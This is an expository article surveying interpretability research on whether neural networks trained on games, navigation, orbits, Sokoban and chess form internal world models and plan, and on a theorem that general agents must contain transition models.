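Mitchell compares the students' account to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions using circles upon circles instead of a simple mechanism. She suspects that such a collection of rules would be too specific to this version of Othello to adapt to changes such as a ten-by-ten board.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. A third is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

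The networks shared a representation of the board across games. Directions from probes trained on standard Othello could edit the internal board in the first two variants almost as well as directions from each variant's own probes. With scrambled names, the directions for the two games had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. So the format of the internal board doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

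The same moves can lead to different positions in standard Othello and the first variant. When they did, a few components in the fourth and fifth layers signalled which rules to apply. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 48 percent of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68 percent or lower it to 1 percent by strengthening the signal in one direction or the other.

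This representation is more abstract than a collection of rules for one game would suggest. However, the networks had trained on both games in each pair, so the study does not show that they could adapt to new rules or a larger board. They also tracked a position only where training made it useful. Long sequences that are legal in both standard Othello and the game with disappearing discs almost always came from standard Othello in the training data. On these sequences, probes were about 99 percent accurate for the standard board but only 67 percent accurate for the other game's board.

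### Rows, columns and boxes

A network's state representation may divide the world into different parts than a person would choose. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku requires every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid to contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The network solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles correctly.

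Probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box, although linear probes for the digit in each cell were never more than about 80 percent accurate. There are 243 such facts about rows, columns and boxes, one for each combination of 9 digits and 27 rows, columns and boxes. A solver needs these facts to find the next digit, because a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box.

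To test whether the network used these facts, the researchers recorded its top choice for the next step in 300 puzzles. They then edited the activations as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. Editing the middle layers changed the top choice in more than 99 percent of cases.

Local rules then turn this information into a decision. The last layer contains 91 neurons that each respond to a single cell, with one or two for each of the 81 cells. Each neuron activates when its cell has only one possible digit left, and it raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell about equally. Earlier layers have nearly always scored the correct digit above the other eight, so this equal increase is enough. In puzzles with two cells that each had only one possible digit, switching off the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct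 digit by 0.59 on average.

Othello-GPT combines a representation of the whole board with local rules in much the same way. Many local rules help build this representation and find the legal moves from it. Because these rules all contribute to the same representation, later ones can correct an earlier mistake, as they did when neuron 421 pushed C4 the wrong way. Researchers have not found a short algorithm behind the rules, but they have not ruled one out.

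## Can a network navigate Manhattan without a coherent map?

Researchers found Othello-GPT's representation of the board by looking inside the network. Its moves alone would have been weaker evidence, because a program can make legal moves without any model of the board. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

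In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue for stricter tests of a network's output and demonstrate theirs on transformers that give taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example contained, in order, a starting intersection, a destination, compass directions such as "north, northwest, east", and an end-of-ride marker. The networks never received the underlying street map, which has 4,580 intersections.

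The researchers trained three networks on different kinds of route. The first trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, computed between the endpoints of real taxi rides from 2014. The second trained on 31 million routes computed with random traffic delays added to the streets. The third trained on 91 million random walks, which start anywhere and wander the streets for up to 100 moves.

On new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96 to 99 percent of the three networks' rides were valid, and 97 percent of the shortest-route network's rides were the shortest possible.

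### Two routes to the same corner

The turns a taxi can make depend on where it is, regardless of how it got there. If two routes lead to the same corner and the destination is the same, the network should allow the same continuations after both. To test this, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. A pair of routes failed if the network gave any turn in any continuation a probability below 1 percent.

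Routes that end at different corners should allow different continuations. According to a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, if two states are not interchangeable, some continuation is possible from only one of them. The difference may appear only after several steps. For example, two corners may both allow a turn north, but only one allows north and then east. The researchers measured recall, the share of these real differences that appeared in the network's output, and precision, the share of differences in its output that were real.

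They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. These are the results for each network, in percent:

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corner, pairs passed | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Different corners, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
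| Different corners, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns forced | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| Valid rides, 10% forced | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| Valid rides, 75% forced | 0 | 0 | 51 |

With a threshold of 1 percent, the random-walk network distinguished different corners almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same corner differently. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised its pass rate on the same-corner test to 99 percent but reduced its recall to 11 percent, because almost any turn then counted as allowed.

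The random-walk network still completed 93 percent of rides when half its turns were forced, so MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* overstated the problem when it reported that detours made all the navigation models fail. A similar difference between networks appeared in Othello, where one trained on random games passed the equivalent of the same-corner test 98 percent of the time and one trained on championship games never did. Vafa's explanation is that random play shows a network the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

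### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's rides implied. They generated rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program drew the streets one at a time. It used real streets wherever a ride followed them. When a ride took an impossible turn, the program added a new street in that direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection best fit the turns that followed.

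The resulting map contained streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain these flaws, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct rides at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these corrupted rides looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

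### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a preprint from September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that it contains a highly faithful map.

For each of 4,516 intersections, the researchers averaged the network's activity over rides that reached it, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the network's activity. On new rides, the intersection whose average best matched the current activity in layer 18 was the taxi's true position 99.7 percent of the time.

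To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose it is at corner X, one move west of its destination, so the right move is east. Another corner, T, is one move south of the destination, so from there the right move is north. If u_X and u_T are the directions for the two corners, the researchers changed the activity h in layer 11 to

h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

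and checked whether the network now chose north. In a trial of 200 such scenes, it chose the move that was right from T 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent after edits with random intersections and never without an edit. In the full test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked at least once for 99.3 percent of them and more than half the time for 94 percent.

A map has to show which intersections the streets connect, not just list the intersections. In the street-steering test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersection's signal grew the most. For 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets, it was the intersection where the move leads, and for 93.3 percent that intersection was among the top five. They also trained probes to read from the network's activity where each possible turn would lead,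 including turns the taxi didn't take. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections they had not been trained on. These results are evidence of a transition model, which the Othello experiments did not provide.

The network computes its position mainly from its own recent positions. When the researchers erased those positions from its activity partway through a ride, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they kept only the last six, accuracy was 91.7 percent.

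The network chooses among the legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of its activity that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The bearing they read from it had a median error of 18 degrees. Setting the compass to a different bearing made the taxi travel that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they deleted the compass, at least 99.5 percent of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 percent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 percent.

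Favouring turns that point towards the goal is a local rule. The network uses it together with a model of the streets, and on this account it doesn't need to compare whole routes.

### How overlapping codes lead to illegal turns

The network's activity at each step is a list of 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. The network encodes 4,516 intersections as directions, so some have to overlap, which is called superposition. It packs them more tightly than it has to, with 90 percent of their variation in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the closest other direction.

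The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so if the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 300, the intersection with the closest code registers about 200, even though the taxi isn't there. Noise that adds 100 to the wrong intersection's signal is enough to make the two equal. If the true signal drops to 150, the wrong one registers about 100, and noise of only 50 is enough.

The true signal tends to be weaker when the destination is far away or the route is unlikely. Training rides started a median of 9 moves from their destinations, because random walks often loop back, whereas the rides used to produce the tangled map started 32 moves away. Only 0.1 percent of training steps involved a taxi that had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such steps made up 5.4 percent of those in the researchers' rerun of the map test but accounted for 57 percent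 of the rides that left the street network.

Most mix-ups do no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar codes. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the real one, and the network can use recent positions to correct the mistake. The network's internal position was wrong on about 1.5 percent of steps in these rides, and it recovered within five moves 68 percent of the time.

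Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what had gone wrong. They then removed the noise from the position code, leaving the true signal in place, and measured how much less likely an illegal turn became:

| What went wrong | Share of illegal turns | Drop in probability without noise |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with a related code had the strongest signal | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection had the strongest signal, but others still promoted an illegal turn | 24% | 90% |
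| The true signal was so weak that an intersection with an unrelated code won | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for giving up the ride was active and the noise was high | 16% | 74% |
| The network gave illegal turns almost no probability, but the random draw picked one | 6% | not measured |

These mistakes may also explain why the corrupted rides gave a tidier map. Changing one direction at random leaves the rest of the ride intact. But if the network's internal position is wrong, its later turns may suit a different part of the city, and the drawing program has to add an odd street to get there.

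### Repairing the position signal

As a further check, the researchers added the direction for the true intersection to the network's activity after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success under forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the pass rate on the same-corner test rose from 52 to 69 percent. Their baseline for forced detours was higher than the 51 percent in the original study.

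The repair therefore prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the same-corner failures. A better-placed repair might prevent more, but so far a weak position signal explains illegal turns on long rides well and the other two kinds of failure only partly.

The network can fail the same-corner test even when it encodes the correct corner. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including 94 that failed, the network's activity encoded the correct corner after both routes. The researchers then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The pass rate fell from 98 percent for destinations up to four moves away to 17 percent for destinations more than 60 moves away. Longer continuations contain more illegal turns, and a single disagreement about one of them fails the pair.

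Vafa and colleagues had judged networks only by their output, counting a network as recovering the map if it could generate all the possible routes and no others. The random-walk network still fails by that standard, but the new evidence undermines the inference that its bad routes reflect an incoherent internal map. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026.

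### The networks without a good map

The defence covers only one of the three original networks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other two, with very different results:

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
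| Probes name the intersection a turn leads to | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose code gives the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

Yet the shortest-route network found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs with a working compass and, at best, a poor map. Its training routes covered about one in seven possible pairs of intersections, and routes between neighbouring addresses share most of their turns, so a new ride was probably much like those in its training. A single forced detour could take the taxi off these familiar routes. At a detour rate of 1 percent, a third of its rides failed.

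The network's map may be better than these figures suggest. In a separate experiment, trained probes read the taxi's current position with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for the averaged directions. But the probes' directions were worse for teleporting the taxi, so the network may leave much of this information unused when choosing turns.

A good map doesn't guarantee good navigation either. Jayden Teoh and colleagues had trained two smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. Their maps scored about the same overall as the large network's, but one network's internal positions were wrong only a third as often and the other's only a sixth as often. They completed about 78 percent of rides with forced detours.

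Beckmann and colleagues also retrained one of these smaller networks to see what it learned first. After 5,000 of 300,000 training steps, the codes for 99 percent of intersections gave the exact set of legal turns, but they reliably distinguished only 40 percent of intersections. The network had grouped corners by their exits long before it had a precise position for each one. Testing only its next turns at that stage would not have shown how poor its map was.

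### Planets without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, without a theory of force. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity. People have gone from good predictions to world models "all the time", Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. His team wanted to know whether AI had done the same.

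In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output forces instead, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system's planets. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

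Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When the predictions came from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on separate rules of thumb for each task.

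A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network may have been unable to work it out from the positions. But the researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time the search found m₁/eʳ, which is still not Newton's law.

The objection from Manhattan could apply here too, because the orbit study also judges a network by its output. The network might encode the quantities that determine the force but fail to use them after a little extra training. Vafa and colleagues anticipated this argument, writing that the inner workings of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data, and that probes can't show which of several encodings a network uses. Teleportation partly answers the point about use, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test the orbit network.

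They do dispute another finding in the 2025 paper. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the board, and the output boards often had the wrong discs but the right legal moves. They took this as a sign that the networks group positions by their legal moves instead of modelling the board. But the Manhattan network also groups intersections by their legal moves, and it still has a precise code for nearly every intersection.

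Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit network in *From Kepler to Newton*, and their results suggest that its internal map really was poor. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear readout of position from these tokens had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances, let alone forces. But Liu and colleagues examined only the token encodings, and a network that predicts positions almost perfectly may well represent them better in later layers.

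They then trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough in principle, since for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t),

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the rest. In these simulations the central mass never changed, so the current position determined the acceleration.

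When the networks received only two past positions, probes could read the force from their activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but probes could now read the size and shape of the whole elliptical orbit (R² of about 0.998). The networks with the longer history also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues did not use interventions to test whether the networks relied on these quantities.

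An ellipse is a global model of an orbit, while Newton's law gives the next position from the last two. A network that fails to apply Newton's law may therefore still have a model of the whole orbit. Whether the original network has one is an open question. If it does, that model did not help with forces. After further training on a few correct examples, the network still gave wrong answers for the rest.

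## Can planning arise in systems trained without a model?

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target. A single wrong move can make the level unsolvable, whereas a taxi driver who takes a wrong turn in Manhattan can usually make up for it a few blocks later. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. A box that reaches its target too soon may also block the others, so the move that looks best at the moment is often a mistake.

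Programs for box-pushing puzzles usually use a transition model to search through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to play well without the model or the search. Their agent, which is trained by a model-free method, receives the level as a picture and moves up, down, left or right. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

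The network has three convolution layers, each of which keeps its own set of numbers for every square and updates them from the square's immediate surroundings. The layers run three times before each move, and the network keeps its numbers from one move to the next. (Every square also receives a rough summary of the whole grid, so the design is not strictly local.)

### An agent that benefits from waiting

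After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for a design that simulated future moves. Fixed reflexes could also produce a high score, but they wouldn't improve with extra time, so Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent did. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and its success rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5 percent. A simpler network with a memory but no grid of numbers did not improve with waiting.

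Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI later trained a copy of the agent, which they describe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They looked at the levels that the copy solved only with extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The researchers also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. So most of the circles probably served to give the agent more time to compute.

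### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require more than such behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The agent doesn't need a separate transition model to make those predictions.

They trained two kinds of probe on an agent of the same design. For each square, one predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction the next one would go. The other predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, yet did far better than a probe that received the level itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so each square's numbers seem to encode its own part of the plan.

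The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the level, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The researchers then made the agent wait for five steps, and the arrows matched its later moves more closely with each round of computation.

To test whether the agent followed the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the squares of the short route "never" and to add one arrow at the start of the long route. The network had to fill in the rest. With edits in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8 percent of cases when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 80.6 percent when they were for a box. Random edits of similar size had this result in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

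These levels were simple and hand-made. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that edits to a box's direction worked only 49 percent of the time on average. The figure rose to 82 percent when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously strand the box. For edits to the agent's own direction, the figures were 7 and 21 percent.

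When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A planner would do the same, but the figures may also be low because the edits were too crude. They changed one square and left contradictory information on the others.

The same study distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which requires generating several candidate plans and choosing among them. The researchers could not find any internal estimate of how good a plan was, and the agent did not need more time on levels where A* has to expand more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search in this sense.

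### A route that grows square by square

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights as well as its activity and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number for every square of the level. In one channel, a high number on a square means "a box here will go right". Other channels represent the remaining directions or the agent's own movements.

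They counted 59 channels that carry parts of routes. When they erased what these channels remembered from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Directly editing the channels for the agent's walk changed its next move 53 percent of the time, compared with the 21 percent that the researchers had achieved with probes. The probes had also given weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan.

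The weights show how the routes come about. The network first marks a square or two next to each box and each target. Its main rule then extends a route by one square at a time in the same direction, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6. An arrow means "push right from here":

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
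|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| Round 1 | → | → | | → | → | |
| Round 2 | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two ends meet after two rounds. Working only from the box would take four.

A second, weaker rule lets a route turn a corner, so the network extends routes straight ahead when it can. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop the route. The extension rules then spread these negative numbers back along the route and erase its last few squares, so a different route can grow from an earlier turning.

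In one level, the route growing back from the target went straight past the right turning and ended at a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall, the first route faded, and the network found the turning. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the first route no longer faded, and the network produced a plan straight through the wall.

The network therefore builds a plan for the whole level by repeating a local rule many times, much as the distances in the maze spread outward from the exit. The rule contains part of a transition model, covering one push at a time. It marks the square to the right because a box lands there when the agent pushes it right, and it leaves out moves that a wall blocks. The network learned this without being trained to predict where boxes land or which moves are possible.

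If this account is right, strengthening the local rule should let the agent build longer plans. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. In the 2024 study, it failed in winding corridors once the grid reached 16 by 16, however long it had to think. The last part of the network fits only one grid size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe for the next move. In 2025 they multiplied the weights of the extension rules by 1.2, and the agent solved winding levels of up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. The original weights had apparently been too weak to maintain a long route.

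### A race between routes

The 2025 study also found that the network chooses among plans, which the earlier study had missed. In one level, a box could take two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, and both were active at first. The channels for different directions suppress one another on each square, and within two steps the slightly stronger route had switched off the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

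However, the agent doesn't add up the penalties it would receive for the steps in each route, and the numbers in its channels don't reflect a route's length. It usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The agent still compares routes before it chooses one, so this counts as planning.

Two boxes may also have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a separate set of channels, where the suppression doesn't affect it, and moves it to the main set once the first push is over.

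Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Safety researchers described such systems in theory in 2019, out of concern that the goal a system learns might differ from the one its developers rewarded. In this agent the difference is harmless because it concerns only how the agent comes to prefer short routes. The detailed analysis covers one small network, and 21 of its 96 channels still have no clear meaning. However, the researchers found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

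### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a network normally guides a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it had to choose a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A slightly smaller network playing without search has reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

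The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept only those that Leela solved, that a much weaker network could not solve, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

If Leela looks ahead, the activity at h4 should matter before any piece has moved. To test this, Jenner and colleagues chose a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but made almost no difference to the weaker network. Then, while Leela processed the original puzzle, they used activation patching to replace its activity at one square in one layer with activity from the altered puzzle.

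In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing it at the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

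They also found an attention component that often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this connection lowered the odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Other components follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles where the winning line continues past the third move, the researchers took the components for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's landing square. This lowered the odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases, while blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece, such as a rook, could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

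A probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the third with 92 percent accuracy. Probes of the same kind reached 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

These numbers come from selected puzzles, so they show that Leela can look ahead but not how often it does so in ordinary games. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece sacrificed there. In the other 17 percent, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection mattered less than the component's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, so their evidence supports look-ahead but not yet planning.

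### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle start a line of verse and look for a rhyme only at the end. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit".

Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The chosen word therefore affects the words before it.

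The model represents two candidate rhymes at once, which suggests that it chooses between them. But the experiment does not show that it computes how each line would go before it selects a word. It may select the rhyme by association and then generate a line that leads to it.

### Planning or a trained reflex?

A network can also learn from examples of a planner's decisions. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned in this way to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The two would be hard to tell apart in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones a planner can work out a new answer, while a network that responds by reflex is limited to the answers it learned in training.

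Leela's ability to plan may have come partly from its training data and inputs. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version. It also received, for every square, a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so it didn't have to discover how the pieces move. Chrestien and colleagues likewise trained their Sokoban network on solutions from conventional planning programs, and Claude learned from poems by people who may well have chosen their rhymes in advance. The Sokoban agent of Guez and colleagues had no such examples and learned only from rewards.

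How a network was trained doesn't show whether it plans. A network trained to imitate a planner may find it easiest to plan, and one trained by trial and error can end up with reflexes instead. Finding future moves in a network with a probe doesn't prove that it plans either, because a network that recognises a standard sacrifice might encode the whole sequence of moves as one pattern.

An intervention can tell us more if it changes the future a network imagines but not its present situation. If the network plans, its choice should change to suit the new future, and in Sokoban it did. Blocking the short route and placing one arrow at the start of the long route was enough to make the network build the rest of the long route. Putting positive numbers at a wall produced a route through it. The real level stayed the same throughout, so a reflex that maps the level straight to a move can't explain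 these changes.

The evidence from Leela is weaker on this point. Jenner and colleagues disrupted information about future moves and measured how much less probability Leela gave the right move. A reflex that recognises the sacrifice on g6 might also depend on h4 being free, so disrupting information about h4 would damage it too. The experiment with the piece-movement components is harder to explain as a reflex, because it concerns what a piece could do after it reaches its new square.

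A stricter test would use a position with two promising first moves. Researchers would edit Leela's internal record of what follows the better move so that this move appears to lose, and check whether the network switches to the second move. They could then edit the record for the second move in the same way and see whether the network switches back.

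## Must a general agent contain a world model?

The Sokoban agent learned part of a model of how boxes move, though nobody gave it one. Some researchers think every sufficiently capable agent must learn at least part of a model of its environment. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature.

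In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) repeat a standard criticism of Conant and Ashby's claim that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby proved, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. They counted this list of responses as a model. But a regulator could meet this condition by responding to every state in the same way. For example, if a pond keeps its level as long as the sluice gate stays open, a keeper who leaves it open regulates the pond perfectly, even if they don't know how the pond works.

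Rodney Brooks, who had called the world its own best model, took the opposite side in 1991, arguing that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without building an explicit representation of its surroundings. A robot that turns whenever its bumper touches something can get around a room without a map of the furniture.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the dispute with a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. They use "world model" to mean a transition model.

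### Goals made of many steps

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, such as the probability that pushing a stiff door opens it. These probabilities never change.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal is due now, at the next step or eventually. The agent can satisfy a composite goal by completing any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

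Even the best possible agent may fail through bad luck, so the theorem compares an agent's success rate with the best achievable one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.05 must achieve it with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n > 1.

The agent's policy, which gives its action for every goal and every history so far, then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

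|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.05, the error is at most √(0.42 / 95), or about 0.066. Making the goals about four times as deep would halve this bound. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on deep enough goals.

### What the first action reveals

To see where the estimate comes from, suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 30 percent of its pushes. Researchers have it choose between two incompatible goals by first pressing a button. If it presses the green button, it must then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times. If it presses the red button, the door must open more than k times in 50 pushes. Pressing the button counts as one sub-goal and each push as two (going to the door and pushing it, then the outcome), so each goal has a depth of 101.

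The better choice depends on k:

| k | Chance of success after green | Chance of success after red |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 33% | 67% |
| 14 | 45% | 55% |
| 15 | 57% | 43% |
| 16 | 68% | 32% |

The best possible agent presses red up to k = 14 and green from k = 15. Dividing 15 by 50 gives an estimate of 0.3, which is correct. The researchers use only the robot's first action for each k, so they never need to watch it push the door.

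A weaker agent may switch at a different k, but only within a limited range. If δ is 0.05, it can press the worse button only when that button's chance is at least 95 percent of the better one's. The ratio is 81 percent at k = 14 and 76 percent at k = 15, so the agent still has to switch at 15. An agent with a δ of 0.9 could switch anywhere from 11 to 19, which gives an estimate between 0.22 and 0.38. The formula allows larger errors than these because it has to hold in every case.

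This kind of goal is a problem for Brooks's view. The robot sees the door throughout, but it has to commit before the first push. It can't look at the world to find out how often the door will open, so its choice must already reflect the odds.

Rare events are an exception. A door that opens on one push in a hundred has a 61 percent chance of staying shut through all 50 pushes. A competent agent will therefore press green even at k = 0, and the estimate will be zero, as it would be for a door that opens on one push in a thousand. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited depth or some failures may not have to learn such unlikely transitions.

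### A test in small random worlds

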